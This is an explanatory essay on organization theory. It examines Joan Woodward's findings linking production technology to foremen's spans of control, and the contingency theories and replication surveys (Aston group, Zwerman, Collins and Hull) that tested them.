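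The first-line spans are harder to explain this way. Fragmentation rises and then falls along Woodward's scale, as the spans do, but a foreman who has to satisfy several departments should have less time for each worker, which would suggest a narrower span. Impersonality could explain the wide spans in mass production, since written instructions save the foreman from giving them in person. But control is even less personal in process plants, where spans are narrowest. To explain those spans, we also have to consider that an automated plant has few operators.

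In 1972, Reeves and Turner compared three factories that used batch production. One made large, complex electronic equipment and had 500 employees, another made precise hydraulic equipment and had 700, and the third made men's bespoke suits and had over a thousand. The suit factory was much calmer than the other two, which were in continual crisis. In those two, parts ran short, departments disagreed about how far an order had got, and staff spent much of their energy chasing whichever job was most urgent that day.

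Reeves and Turner traced the difference to products and markets. The two engineering factories had far more products, components and sequences of operations than the suit factory, and less certainty about demand. Reeves and Turner pointed out that there are millions of ways to schedule just nine jobs on three machines. Even a single machine can take nine jobs in 362,880 orders. No planning department could collect all the information it needed, so the plans were always out of date. The suit factory, by contrast, knew its capacity and how many suits it had to make each week.

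This comparison supports the idea that batch producers differ in ways that Woodward's three groups don't capture. It examined planning rather than foremen's spans, but it suggests one reason spans varied so much among mass producers. A foreman who has to chase missing parts all day has less time for subordinates than one whose work runs to schedule. The comparison also makes the control system seem less like an independent cause, since the products and the market largely determined how well control could work.

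Woodward listed made-to-measure suits as an example of the simplest kind of unit production, yet this factory made them in weekly batches with methods close to mass production. The measurements presumably differed from customer to customer, but the factory knew in advance what sort of differences to expect. A custom-made product can therefore be fairly routine to make.

Impersonal control could also go further than production required. In one firm, department managers had targets for quantity, quality and every category of cost, along with a shelf of manuals describing each part of their jobs. The stated aim was for a senior manager walking through at a quarter to eleven to know which bit of floor the cleaner was supposed to be cleaning. Control this detailed seems to have come more from anxiety than from what the technology required.

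### Steelworks and the meaning of process production

Modern chemical plants of the 1950s combined continuous flow, automation and small crews, so we can't tell from Woodward's process group which of them mattered. Steelworks help to separate them because they had process production without the small crews. If flow alone produced the typical process structure, steelworks should have had it too, but they resembled mass producers. Mintzberg therefore concluded that Woodward's findings about process firms are really about automated production.

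We would expect this from the explanation of the spans. If people rather than machines carry out a standardized process, the firm needs rules for them, and a foreman can supervise many workers who follow the same rules. The evidence is thin, however, because Mintzberg was describing the general structure of steel companies and gave no first-line spans for them.

Steelworks may not be pure process producers, because they make liquid metal and then shape it into separate pieces. Woodward had two extra categories for combined systems, one of them for firms that made crystalline substances by a process and then prepared them for sale by standardized methods. If a steelworks is a similar mixture, it might resemble a mass producer because of the shaping rather than the lack of automation. Comparing foremen's spans at the furnaces and in the rolling mills of the same works would be a better test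 of this.

Robert Keller, John Slocum and Gerald Susman found in 1974 that organic process firms were significantly more successful than bureaucratic ones. The relationship was stronger in plants that belonged to larger companies. These plants tended to have longer runs and to do little besides production. This suggests that Woodward's description fits best where process production is least mixed with other work, but it doesn't separate the effect of flow from that of automation.

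If Mintzberg is right about automation, first-line spans should narrow when a mass producer automates its line, even if it keeps making the same standard items. They would not narrow if the firm cut its foremen at the same rate as its operators.

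## The contingency theory that followed

Woodward's 1965 book concludes, as Talking About Organizations summarizes it, that no single way of organizing is best for every industrial firm. Contingency theory grew from this conclusion and replaced classical advice such as planning ahead, keeping records and holding the span of control to about six people. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, calls that advice simple-minded but thought it had worked, because growing firms had few models to copy besides railroads, armies and the Catholic Church.

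### From the survey to a recommendation

The argument from Woodward's data to advice for managers runs roughly as follows.

1. Firms with different kinds of production typically have different structures, including different first-line spans.
2. Within each kind of production, successful firms tend to be close to the median.
3. So the structures of successful firms differ from one kind of production to another.
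4. Being close to the median helps a firm to succeed.
5. So managers should choose the structure that is typical for their kind of production.

The survey supports the first three statements, at least for the characteristics on which successful firms were typical. The fourth is a causal claim inferred from a correlation, and the fifth is a recommendation based on that claim. Even if a typical structure helps, the recommendation holds only if the median is near the best available structure and the benefits of changing to it outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose a mass producer has 480 operators and sixteen foremen, so that each foreman supervises 30 operators. To reach the typical span of 48, it would have to reduce the foremen to ten. If the foremen spend their days chasing missing parts, the ten who remain may fall behind.

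The claim that "there is no one best way to organize" needs less support than this recommendation, because it means only that the same principles don't suit every firm. Successful mass producers tended to apply the classical principles, but Dawson reports that these seemed detrimental to success in unit and process production. This is still a correlation, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the principles work everywhere.

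Later summaries tend to merge the steps. In *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations*, Perrow (2010) wrote that the most successful firms "matched their structures to their technologies". "Matched" suggests that managers chose their structures deliberately, although they often did not know that their spans were unusual. In a 1973 article, Perrow was already fairly confident in recommending a highly structured organization for predictable, routine work, but he admitted that some studies had found that technology affected structure and others had not, largely because researchers defined technology so differently.

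### Change and uncertainty

Woodward's categories are hard to apply to a hospital or a research laboratory. Several writers of the 1960s proposed more general properties of work, and in *The Management of Innovation*, Burns and Stalker (1961) used the rate at which a firm's technology and market change. They thought that stable conditions suit a mechanistic system, their term for a roughly bureaucratic organization, and that changing conditions suit an organic system better because change keeps producing problems that fall within nobody's job.

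Burns and Stalker give no figures for spans in their descriptions of the two systems, and the descriptions support opposite predictions. In a mechanistic firm, a superior can settle many questions quickly. For example, no rule defines how late a worker may arrive, but the boss can decide in a moment. That should allow wide spans, but the superior must also settle disputes between specialists who blame each other for faults, which takes longer. In an organic firm, colleagues settle more among themselves, which saves the superior's time, but they also face more new problems on which they may want advice.

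A foreman on a stable assembly line probably answers many quick questions and settles few disputes between specialists, so the wide spans of mass production fit the theory well enough. Process plants fit it less well. Their output changes least, which should make them mechanistic, yet Woodward found that they were organic and had the narrowest first-line spans. Perrow conceded that bureaucratic theory did not make clear how continuous-process firms differed from the rest.

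Later tests have not settled the matter, partly because researchers have measured different things. Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, reviewed the empirical literature and found inconsistencies in how studies had measured the two kinds of structure.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, writing in 1967, examined environmental uncertainty and differences between departments within a firm. A research department usually faces more uncertainty than a production department. According to Perrow, they found that firms performed best when the differences between departments were greatest, as long as the methods of linking them were intermediate in style. They also found that attempts at participative management did harm in routine situations.

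If departments should differ, a firm probably shouldn't have one standard span either. This is an inference, because Perrow reports no spans from their study. Dawson uses British Rail as an example of mixed technology. The company overhauled preserved steam locomotives one at a time, built prototype power cars in small batches and made mainline coaches in large ones. Foremen on these jobs might have needed quite different spans, and the company's average might not have matched any of them.

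### Interdependence

James Thompson, also writing in 1967, classified work by how its parts depend on each other. Dawson describes his three types:

- **Pooled:** The branches of a supermarket chain share a headquarters and its supplies but don't need each other's work. Common rules are enough to coordinate them.
- **Sequential:** Each station on an assembly line works on what the station before it has finished, so the line also needs plans and schedules.
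- **Intensive:** People renovating an old building decide what to do next from what they have just found, so they must keep adjusting to each other.

The seven members of Mintzberg's hypothetical pottery studio have 21 possible communication channels between pairs. If each makes pots independently, they need none of these channels to coordinate their work. If they form a production line, they need six, and if everyone's work depends on everyone else's, they need all 21. In general, *n* people need no channels for pooled work, *n* − 1 for sequential work and up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for intensive work.

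Graicunas's cross relationships come to twice the last figure, because he counted each pair in both directions. He made an exception for routine jobs with little contact between workers, and Thompson's types help explain when it should apply. A supervisor has to spend time only on the links that are not handled by rules, plans or the workers themselves. Other things equal, we therefore expect spans to be widest in pooled work and narrowest in intensive work.

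Mintzberg drew this implication himself for self-contained units such as the Bank of America's branches. But interdependence can't be the whole explanation. He also thought it much easier to supervise twenty operators who all sew red sweatshirts than twenty couturiers who each make a different dress. The couturiers need not depend on each other any more than the operators do. They are harder to supervise because their problems differ, and what the supervisor learns from one dress may not help with the next.

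Thompson's types also put an assembly line and a refinery in the same category, since in both each stage feeds the next. The types can help explain why spans are wider in mass production than in unit production, but not why spans are so narrow in process production.

### Two ways for work to be routine

Perrow's 1967 classification uses two properties of what comes into an organization, whether metal, microchips or the clients of a counselling service. The first is how often workers meet a case that departs from the standard. The second is how analysable such cases are, meaning whether people understand them well enough to apply a known procedure or have to search for a solution. Perrow called all such departures exceptions, even those a worker can settle alone, so many of his exceptions never reach a supervisor.

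| | A known procedure settles them | People must search for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Few non-standard cases | Assembling standard components, with instructions for defective ones | Running an automated plant that rarely fails, but in unfamiliar ways |
| Many non-standard cases | Making suits to measure | Building a prototype aircraft engine |

Dawson uses the components and the engine as examples. The suits and the automated plant are cases of the kind that Woodward's categories cover, and they show that work can be routine in one way and not in another. In the bespoke suit factory, orders can all differ and still be easy to handle. The operators of a chemical plant face very few exceptions, but those are hard to deal with. They may watch normal readings for weeks until the pressure rises and none of the usual causes explains it.

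A made-up example shows how this could affect spans of control. Suppose that in a sewing department each worker brings the supervisor one problem a day that takes six minutes to solve. In a chemical plant, each worker brings one problem every twenty days on average, but it takes two hours. Both supervisors spend an average of six minutes a day on each worker's problems, or five hours a day if they have fifty workers.

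The sewing supervisor's five hours are much the same every day. In the plant, if the problems arise independently, about one day in ten brings five or more of them, which is at least ten hours' work. The supervisor can catch up later on problems that can wait, but a dangerous rise in pressure needs attention at once, so the plant needs a narrower span for the same average load. This may help explain the narrow spans in process production, along with the small number of operators such plants need.

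In Dawson's summary, Perrow concluded that a formal hierarchy suits work with few non-standard cases and little search, and that prototype development needs more informality. Jerald Hage and Michael Aiken found some support for this outside manufacturing. In sixteen American health and welfare agencies, how routine the work was was significantly related to centralization, formalization and specialization. None of these is a measure of span, though, and applying Perrow's two properties to a supervisor's span is again an inference.

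The span also depends on who does the searching. Highly trained staff can work in large units even when their work is complex, as Mintzberg also holds in *Structure in 5's*. A doctor, for instance, may see difficult cases every day without taking any to a superior. Hard cases should narrow a supervisor's span only when the workers can't settle them alone.

### Managers' choices and the cost of a poor fit

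Child (1972), in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*, objected to theories that infer the causes of structure from statistical associations. He thought they treated structure as the product of economic constraints and left out the political process in which powerful people decide what an organization will do. These decisions, which he called strategic choice, cover the organization's structure. Managers may also influence its environment and choose the standards for judging its performance.

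At least one of the earlier theories already included choice. According to the sociologist Gordon Marshall, Burns and Stalker explain management practice mainly by the code of conduct that the chief executive imposes, although they introduce this code only towards the end of their book.

Managers sometimes choose the technology too. Dawson describes David Noble's history of automated machine tools in the United States. Engineers could have developed machines that skilled machinists taught by example, but the industry adopted machines that largely depend on specialist programmers. Noble argued that it did so because these machines gave managers control over the work and let them use less skilled labor, and that the alternative was technically just as flexible. If he was right, managers first wanted a certain kind of supervision and then chose machines that made it possible.

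Technology did not fully determine how firms organized work either. In 1983 Barry Wilkinson found that most firms gave the programming to specialists, but a few deliberately taught it to their operators. Some operators whose managers had kept them out of programming studied it in their spare time and made keys to the control boxes. Child later found three roles for supervisors working with new technology: only making sure that equipment was available, learning to program it, and taking an active part in running it. These roles probably leave different amounts of time for each subordinate, so supervisors with the same machines could manage different numbers of people.

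Contingency theorists can accept much of this and reply that a poor choice costs performance. In 1977 Luthans and Stewart, in *A General Contingency Theory of Management*, wrote that the environment correlates with structure without directly causing it. Managers design the structure, and the organization's performance reflects how well they do so. They expressed the general idea as

*P* = *f*(*E* × *R* × *M*),

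where performance *P* depends on the interaction of the environment *E*, resources *R* and management *M*. (The crosses stand for interaction, not multiplication.) On this account, a span of 48 is neither good nor bad in itself. Randolph and Dess, in *The congruence perspective of organization design*, likewise combined strategic choice with the idea that a good fit between structure and environment leads to high performance.

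This reply weakens the original claim. If managers can choose an unsuitable span and accept worse performance, a count of foremen can't test the theory without a good measure of performance. The reply also matters in practice only if an unsuitable span costs a lot. A mass producer with 480 operators and a span of 24 has twenty foremen, while a typical one of that size would have ten. The extra ten add only about two percent to the combined number of operators and foremen, and a profitable firm could keep them for years, especially if its owners accept modest profits. A span that is too wide might cost more, for example by letting defects through.

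The wide variation in spans among Woodward's mass producers is what we would expect if a poor fit did firms little harm, though differences in their work may also explain it.

*Central perspectives and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) contrasts a deterministic "system-structural" view of organizations with strategic choice, and includes natural selection as another view. If firms with unsuitable structures tend to fail, the survivors' spans of control could come to suit their technology without their managers understanding why. But a firm can usually survive employing ten unnecessary foremen, so selection by failure alone would probably not keep spans close to their best values.

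### Was Woodward a technological determinist?

Critics have often accused Woodward of technological determinism, the view that technology is an independent force with the same effects everywhere. The reference entry *Woodward, Joan* calls the accusation unjust, and *Technology and organization* (2010), an essay in the volume in her honour, says her recognition of contingency helped to counter determinism.

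The strongest evidence for the defense is Woodward's finding about success. She found firms whose structures were far from the median for their technology, and she thought this mattered to their success. If technology fixed a firm's structure, no firm could have an unsuitable one, and advising managers to choose a better fit would be pointless.

Woodward's remark that technology only sets limits was about large-batch and mass production, so it is weaker evidence that she rejected determinism than it may seem. She may have thought that technology determined organization more strictly in refineries than in car factories.

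Dawson's criticism is milder but harder to answer. She accepts that Woodward's work on control systems rules out strict determinism, but thinks Woodward was more excited by the link between technology and structure than by its limits or by firms' reasons for choosing their technologies. Those reasons matter in explaining the spans of control. A foreman may have 48 workers because an assembly line makes it possible, but the firm may have installed the line partly because it wanted fewer skilled workers and more control over the rest.

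## Surveys that repeated the comparison

Between 1968 and 1981, researchers in Britain, the United States and Japan compared technology and structure in other sets of firms. Their surveys bear on two claims. The first, the first-line curve, is that foremen have more subordinates in mass production than in unit or process production. The second, which its critics called the technological imperative, is that technology is the main influence on the whole organization, including its levels of management, its written rules and who makes its decisions. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a refinery and a car plant with the same number of employees could have equal numbers of levels and rules but very different numbers of workers per foreman.

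Harvey, who wanted to rank firms by product change, found early support for the technological imperative in 43 industrial organizations in 1968. Van Niekerk reports that firms with less product change had more specialized departments, more levels of authority and more managers relative to other staff, while size was unrelated to structure. Harvey examined fewer features than Woodward, and van Niekerk's list of them does not include foremen's spans. In 1969, a group in Birmingham published nearly the opposite result about size.

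### The Aston group in the English Midlands

Derek Pugh led a research unit at a Birmingham college that later became the University of Aston. In the 1960s the unit collected data from 52 organizations in the area, each with more than 250 employees. Thirty-one were manufacturers, including makers of toys and vehicles, and the others included shops and the public water department.

Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey (1969), in *Operations technology and organization structure*, used this sample to test the technological imperative. They distinguished operations technology (the equipment and the order of the work) from materials technology (for instance, how uniform the materials are) and knowledge technology (what knowledge the work requires). They measured only operations technology. Perrow's two properties, how often non-standard cases arise and how hard they are to solve, belong to knowledge technology.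 The survey therefore didn't test the meaning of "technology" closest to the difference between bespoke and routine work.

The researchers scored each organization on how automated its equipment was, how rigid its sequence of operations was, how precisely it could evaluate those operations and how continuous its production was. These scores tended to rise and fall together, so they combined them into a single scale called workflow integration. They measured structure in a similar way, for example by counting how many procedures from a prepared list an organization had standardized.

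Workflow integration had no substantial relationship with the main measures of structure. Larger organizations had more specialists, standard procedures and paperwork, whatever their technology. Organizations that depended heavily on others, such as a parent company, concentrated authority near the top or outside the organization. The group found much the same among the 31 manufacturers alone. They also ranked organizations by Woodward's categories and found moderate relationships, which became negligible once they allowed for size.

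The survey that did most to discredit the technological imperative did, however, find a few measures that varied with technology. They included the number of subordinates per first-line supervisor, the proportion of employees who supervised the workflow, and the proportions who worked in design, methods or inspection. All of these are simple counts of people in particular jobs.

A reader who saw only the group's broader measures might miss this result and conclude that technology made no difference to foremen. Van Niekerk explains that the group combined the ratio of subordinates to supervisors with several other items, such as written records of job performance, into a measure of line control. Technology was unrelated to line control among the manufacturers, although some of its relationships with job counts remained.

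A relationship between span and technology need not follow Woodward's curve, though. Van Niekerk does not report whether the ratio rose and then fell from unit to process production, or simply rose or fell with workflow integration. An ordinary correlation can miss a rise and fall because it measures how well a straight line fits the data. Suppose we number unit, mass and process production 1, 2 and 3, and give each of the 78 firms in Woodward's chart its group's average span. The best-fitting straight line then falls by between five and six workers per step and accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in spans. Someone who relied on it would conclude that technology hardly matters to foremen's spans, even though technology determines them completely in this simplified example. Hickson and colleagues used nonlinear as well as linear analysis, so their method could have detected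 a rise and fall.

### A compromise based on size

To reconcile their results with Woodward's, the Aston group proposed that technology affects only the parts of an organization that the workflow touches directly. Those parts make up most of a small firm, because everyone works close to the shop floor. In a large firm, specialist departments and standard procedures separate many managers from production, so technology affects little beyond the jobs tied to the workflow.

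In a chemical works with 150 employees, the chief executive may well help decide what to do when the plant breaks down, and the few managers all have to understand the process. A chemical works with 5,000 employees has a personnel department that could use the same forms and grades if the company made cars. But both need someone to supervise the control room operators, whose work depends on the plant.

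The compromise limits the technological imperative to small organizations, but it implies that technology should affect first-line spans in organizations of any size. It also gives one reason why Woodward found wider effects than the Aston group, since her survey included firms with as few as 100 employees and theirs excluded any with 250 or fewer.

The group worked out this interpretation after seeing the results, so it needed a fresh test. John Child and Roger Mansfield published one in 1972, the same year Child objected that theories of this kind leave out managers' choices. They applied the Aston measures to 83 businesses across Britain in electronics, pharmaceuticals, confectionery, advertising, insurance and daily newspapers. These businesses averaged 1,542 employees, compared with 3,370 in the Aston sample.

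If technology matters more in smaller organizations, it should have been more closely related to structure in this sample. But Van Niekerk reports that the correlations with workflow integration were very similar in the two studies, and that the correlations with size were much stronger in the new one. This is only weak evidence against the compromise, because an organization with 1,500 employees is still large enough to have specialist departments. Child and Mansfield also found some support for the compromise in their own data, where technology was generally more closely related to structure in small organizations.

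Child and Mansfield agreed with the Aston group that size mattered more than technology for the organization as a whole. Their results for chief executives were closer to Woodward's, since among the manufacturers these executives' spans tended to widen higher up the technology scales. Van Niekerk gives no such result for foremen, so Child and Mansfield's study adds more to the argument about the technological imperative than to the evidence for the curve in first-line supervisors' spans.

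Other evidence for the compromise is weaker than it may seem. According to Human Kinetics' *Relationship between technology and organizational structure*, a textbook extract, Donald Gerwin reviewed five studies in 1979 in which technology was associated with formalization, the use of written rules and documents. The relationship disappeared when he controlled for size. The extract says this suggests that technology affects formalization more in smaller organizations, but that doesn't follow. Controlling for size shows roughly the average relationship among organizations of similar size. To find out whether the relationship is stronger in small organizations, a researcher has to measure it separately in small and large ones, or test whether it changes with size.

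The dissertation *An analysis of relationships among size, technology and structure* tests this more directly. Its hypotheses were that technology would affect structure in small firms but not in large ones. The results were mixed. Formalization, specialization and the number of levels depended on size, to a degree that varied with technology. Some other features were unrelated to either size or technology. The two therefore seem to interact, but not as neatly as the Aston group suggested.

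### Whether size is a separate cause

Controlling for size may also hide some of technology's influence. Howard Aldrich reanalyzed the Aston figures in 1972 and argued that an organization chooses its technology deliberately and that other features, including its size, follow from this choice. Suppose a company installs an assembly line, hires 2,000 people to work on it, and then writes rules because so many people are hard to manage without them. If we compare the company only with others of the same size, the line seems to have no effect on the rules, even though the company would have needed fewer rules without the line.

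Pugh and Hickson replied that nobody could settle this with data collected at a single time. They accepted that Aldrich's sequence seemed likely in some cases, but they thought the same of the idea that size causes structure. Their answer is fair, but it means that their survey could not show that technology was unimportant as a cause. It showed that an organization's size predicts much of its structure, and that knowing its technology as well usually adds little to the prediction.

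A smaller study by Inkson and colleagues in 1970 did follow organizations over time, comparing 14 of them at two points four to five years apart. They suggested that growth adds specialists and procedures but that shrinking does not remove them, like a ratchet. If that is right, a factory that has shrunk from 2,000 workers to 800 may still have the rules of a larger one, and its current size would do little to explain them. The ratchet concerns rules and specialized roles, and may not apply to foremen. If a firm laid off workers but kept its foremen, its spans would narrow with no change in technology.

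### Minneapolis–St Paul and Electronics Limited

William Zwerman's survey is the clearest evidence against the first-line curve. Published in 1970, it deliberately replicated Woodward's study in 55 firms in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. According to van Niekerk, Zwerman generally confirmed Woodward's findings linking technology to the wider structure, but found no relationship between the type of production and the first-line span of control. The Aston group found almost the reverse, that technology was related to the ratio of subordinates to supervisors but to little of the wider structure.

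Zwerman's result seems to be strong evidence against a gap as large as the one Woodward found in South Essex, but only weak evidence against a smaller one. Suppose the 55 firms were split into groups of about 18, and that spans within a group had a standard deviation of 20. Woodward's gap of 25 workers between unit and mass production would then be almost four times its standard error, so a survey of that size would be unlikely to miss it. A gap of ten workers would be only one and a half times its standard error, and the survey could easily miss it.

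Zwerman also found that firms whose owners did not manage them tended to have more levels of management, wider spans for the chief executive and lower labor costs. Woodward had found all three at the process end of her scale. If process plants usually belong to large companies with outside shareholders, ownership might explain some of what she attributed to technology. It is less clear why ownership would make the first-line span rise and then fall along that scale.

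The sample may have mattered too. Van Niekerk notes that Zwerman's firms were a slightly different mix from Woodward's. A group of mass producers can have a much lower average span than hers if it includes enough firms like Electronics Limited, where each first-level supervisor had only 15 to 17 subordinates. Of the 51 supervisors studied in its two departments, 24 were at the first level and 27 at higher levels. The firm had an unusually large amount of supervision overall, not just at the first level.

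Electronics Limited also shows how much a span can depend on how researchers count shifts. Its 370 men worked in three shifts, so if the 24 first-level supervisors were spread evenly, eight were on duty at a time. Dividing all 370 men by eight would give a span of 46, very near Woodward's average for mass production, although each supervisor actually directed about 15 men. There is no sign that Woodward's team made this mistake, but surveys that treat shifts differently could produce different spans even for identical factories.

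### How Woodward's thesis could fail while the curve recurred

Reviewers disagreed about whether later research supported Woodward. Donaldson (1976), in *Woodward, Technology, Organizational Structure and Performance*, concluded that it had "disconfirmed" her original thesis. But Ovalle (1981), in *Organizational Technology, Control, and Performance*, listed studies by Harvey, Zwerman, Pradip Khandwalla (1974), and Peter Blau and colleagues (1976, on New Jersey manufacturers) as supporting her general conclusions. Ovalle added that these four studies defined and measured technology and structure differently. They could therefore all be broadly favorable to Woodward without having confirmed the same finding.

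A study could support Woodward's "general conclusions" and still find no such relationship for foremen, as Zwerman did, so Ovalle's list can't settle whether the first-line curve recurred. Ovalle also counts the New Jersey survey as favorable but gives no result for first-line spans. Marsh and Mannari (1981) weighed the same two explanations in Japan in *Technology and size as determinants of the organizational structure of Japanese factories*. Their title concerns structure in general, and the study can't count for or against the first-line curve without its figures for supervisors.

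Ten years after Donaldson's verdict, Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, called the first-line curve "widely replicated". The two statements can both be true because they cover different claims. Donaldson's abstract defines the thesis as the set of propositions for which Woodward presented systematic evidence, and the article's subtitle calls it a universal generalization. That set includes claims about levels of management, administrative staff, chief executives and success. If several of them fail, it is fair to call the set as a whole disconfirmed, even if foremen's spans do rise and fall as Woodward said.

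Collins and Hull also wrote later than Donaldson and could take account of studies that Donaldson could not have seen. Their word "widely" allows for exceptions such as Zwerman. The curve could also recur in many places without technology being its cause, and Collins and Hull themselves attributed it to firm size and task complexity. They could therefore agree with Donaldson that technology was not a general cause of structure and still think that Woodward's figures for foremen described a real pattern.

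The two can't both be right if Donaldson meant that each proposition had failed separately, including the one about first-line spans, but the abstract gives a verdict only on the set as a whole. It also mentions a detailed critique of Zwerman without giving the objections. Zwerman's survey was both a main support for the technological imperative and the clearest evidence against the first-line curve. If Donaldson showed that the survey was unreliable, both the imperative and the doubts about the curve have less support.

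One more survey that finds the highest average span in mass production is weak evidence unless the gaps are large, because mass producers would come out highest of the three groups in about one survey in three even if span had nothing to do with the type of production. Three independent surveys would all give that result by luck only about one time in 27, provided nobody had left out the surveys that came out differently.

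On balance, the evidence for the first-line curve is better than the evidence for the technological imperative, but "widely replicated" overstates it. The Aston group's result supports some link between technology and first-line spans, and Collins and Hull accepted the curve even though they rejected technology as its explanation. But the survey that most deliberately copied Woodward's found no link.

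### Whether typical firms do better

Woodward's finding that successful firms tended to be typical for their technology has held up less well than the curve. Donaldson's review covered performance as well as structure, and its negative conclusion applies to the whole thesis. Ovalle describes the success finding just before listing the four favorable studies, but does not say which of them measured success. A survey can confirm that technology is related to the number of levels without showing that firms with the usual number for their technology do better.

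Zwerman's result for foremen also makes the finding harder to use. If first-line spans in Minneapolis–St Paul did not vary with the type of production, the typical span there was presumably similar for unit, mass and process producers. A mass producer there that aimed for the typical span would then have chosen a different span from a mass producer in South Essex with the same equipment. Either the best span depends on more than technology, or firms do not succeed because their spans are typical.

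A direct test would use the typical spans from one district to predict success in another, measure success from financial records, and follow the firms over time.

Ovalle tested a related idea from Woodward's later work, that technology affects performance mainly through the way managers control the work. The study covered 279 staff in 70 work groups of a United States Air Force educational organization. Several features of control predicted performance strongly, but the path from technology through control to performance was no better than the direct link. The study measured performance by the staff's own perceptions, a weakness similar to that of Woodward's grades for success, and Ovalle called for future research to use objective measures.

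Meier and Bohte later examined Woodward's link between spans of control and performance in 678 Texas public school districts, almost nine times the number of cases in her chart of first-line spans. The districts all do broadly the same kind of work, so they are a good place to study whether span affects performance when technology hardly varies. However, they can't show whether the best span differs between custom and routine work.

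## Statistical studies separating technology from size and task complexity

Collins and Hull concluded that size and task complexity explain Woodward's first-line curve. If they are right, each type of production must tend to go with a particular size or level of task complexity. Task complexity describes the jobs people do and is different from technical complexity, which is Woodward's name for her scale.

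### An invented example

Imagine 120 firms, 40 in each of Woodward's three groups. Each foreman has 50 subordinates if the firm's workers do simple tasks and 10 if they do complex tasks, regardless of the type of production.

| | Firms with simple tasks (span 50) | Firms with complex tasks (span 10) | Average span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 13 | 27 | 23 |
| Mass | 38 | 2 | 48 |
| Process | 3 | 37 | 13 |

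The averages are the same as Woodward's, although task complexity alone determines every span in the table. The type of production is confounded with task complexity, so a researcher who recorded only the type of production would find that it accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in spans. If the researcher also recorded task complexity, the type of production would explain no further variation, because all the firms in a column have the same span.

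The table also shows why such effects are hard to separate in practice. To tell whether mass production matters apart from simple tasks, we need mass producers with complex tasks, but there are only two, and only three process firms have simple tasks. A sample of 95 firms divided in the same proportions would have about four firms in these two cells together, so misjudging the tasks at one or two of those firms could change the result.

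Size can confound the comparison in the same way, but only if it differs between types of production. Woodward found that firm size did not vary with her scale, so it probably didn't produce the differences between her averages, even if it affected spans within each group. The number of people in the production department is a more likely confounder, since a chemical company may employ many chemists, salespeople and maintenance workers but need only a dozen operators on a shift.

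### Collins and Hull's 95 manufacturers

Collins and Hull studied production operations in 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey. They began with the idea that Woodward's curve was a by-product of task variability (how much tasks differ from one another), which depends on the type of production. This idea fits unit and mass production easily, but its fit with process production is less obvious because the product hardly changes. However, the equipment in process production does most of the steady work, so the work left for people may be quite varied, much as Hunt had argued about exceptions.

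Collins and Hull then reviewed earlier research on how much administration different kinds of work require. This led them to consider size, complexity and automaticity (how far the machinery runs by itself) as well. Their two measures of technology, Woodward's types of production and automaticity, each explained little of the variation in first-line spans. They attributed the differences between Woodward's types to the underlying effects of size and task complexity.

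Automaticity did no better than Woodward's types, which makes the conclusion more convincing. If the analysis had used only her types, a defender of technology could have replied that three or so broad groups are too crude and that the boundary between small and large batches is rather arbitrary. Automaticity doesn't depend on that boundary.

They started from variability but ended with complexity, and the difference also matters because work can vary without being hard, as in the bespoke suit factory. If the span depends on complexity rather than variability, custom work calls for a narrow span only when it is also difficult.

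The simplest explanation for the effect of size is arithmetic. A foreman in a department of twelve workers can't have more than twelve subordinates, while a department of sixty might have one foreman or five. To the extent that arithmetic explains the effect, we can learn little from it about how many people a supervisor could handle. Meier and Bohte mention another possibility, that large organizations can afford more specialists, who need little supervision. They also give an argument for the opposite effect, that coordination is harder in a large organization, which would call for narrower spans.

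Adjusting for size can also hide an effect of technology, as Aldrich argued about the Aston figures. Suppose a plant with one foreman on each shift automates its line and so cuts each shift from 48 operators to 12. The new equipment has reduced the foreman's span by 36, but a statistical model that includes the number of operators would show the whole reduction as an effect of size.

### Does this refute Woodward?

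The invented table fits two explanations. Firms that make difficult products may tend both to have complex tasks and to make things singly, in which case the type of production has no influence of its own. Or long runs may make it worthwhile for engineers to break the work into simple tasks, which let a foreman supervise more people, so that task complexity is the mechanism by which mass production widens spans. A survey of 95 firms at one time would give the same figures in either case.

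If the second explanation is right, when a unit producer moves to long runs, its tasks should become simpler and its spans should widen. If the first is right, the move should have little effect unless the product also becomes easier to make. Following firms through such a change would test the explanations better than another survey would.

The second explanation is probably right at least in part, because Woodward found work study most developed in large-batch and mass production, and much of work study consists of simplifying tasks. She also explained the narrow spans in unit and process firms by small groups and informal relations rather than by machinery as such. Collins and Hull's result therefore weakens her explanation less than it weakens the use of her categories for prediction. The difficulty of the work and the number of people doing it are better predictors of a foreman's span,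 and the type of production adds little to them.

Researchers disagree partly because they define technology differently. In a 1967 study based on interviews with supervisors and their employees in a community hospital, Gerald Bell found that spans were narrower where subordinates' jobs were highly complex and where the supervisor's own job was more complex. He concluded that the technological characteristics of the work were key determinants of spans. Collins and Hull also found that task complexity mattered, but concluded that technology explained little. These conclusions seem to conflict only because Bell counted complexity as part of technology, while Collins and Hull treated it as an alternative explanation.

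*Size, Technology, Complexity, and Structural Differentiation* uses the word more as Bell did. It calls the scope of an organization's task a dimension of technology and proposes that scope, rather than size, is the main influence on how finely an organization divides its labor. The evidence supported only a moderate causal connection, and Collins and Hull might have described even a strong one as evidence against the influence of technology.

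Bell's supervisors all worked for the same hospital, so organization size and ownership cannot explain why some had more subordinates than others, as they might in a survey of firms. Differences in department size still could. It is also hard to tell whether the complexity of the supervisors' jobs or of their subordinates' jobs affected the span of control, because supervisors with complex jobs tended to have subordinates with complex jobs. Having few subordinates may also have given some supervisors time to take on more difficult work, so the small span may have led to the complex job.

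To compare the explanations, a researcher has to measure all the factors in the same organizations. Dewar and Simet (1981) did this for complexity, technology and size in *Predictions of the Span of Control*, five years before Collins and Hull published their results.

Bell also found no relationship between administrators' spans and how closely they supervised people. This agrees with Mintzberg's warning that a narrow span need not mean close control, and raises the question of what a span of control measures.

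### Four ways to count the same span

Ouchi and Dowling (1974), in *Defining the Span of Control*, argued that scholars had used "span of control" in so many ways that the term no longer communicated well. They thought the span was still useful as a measure of the closeness of contact between a superior and subordinates. Their data showed that different definitions give very different average spans and different correlations with other features of an organization.

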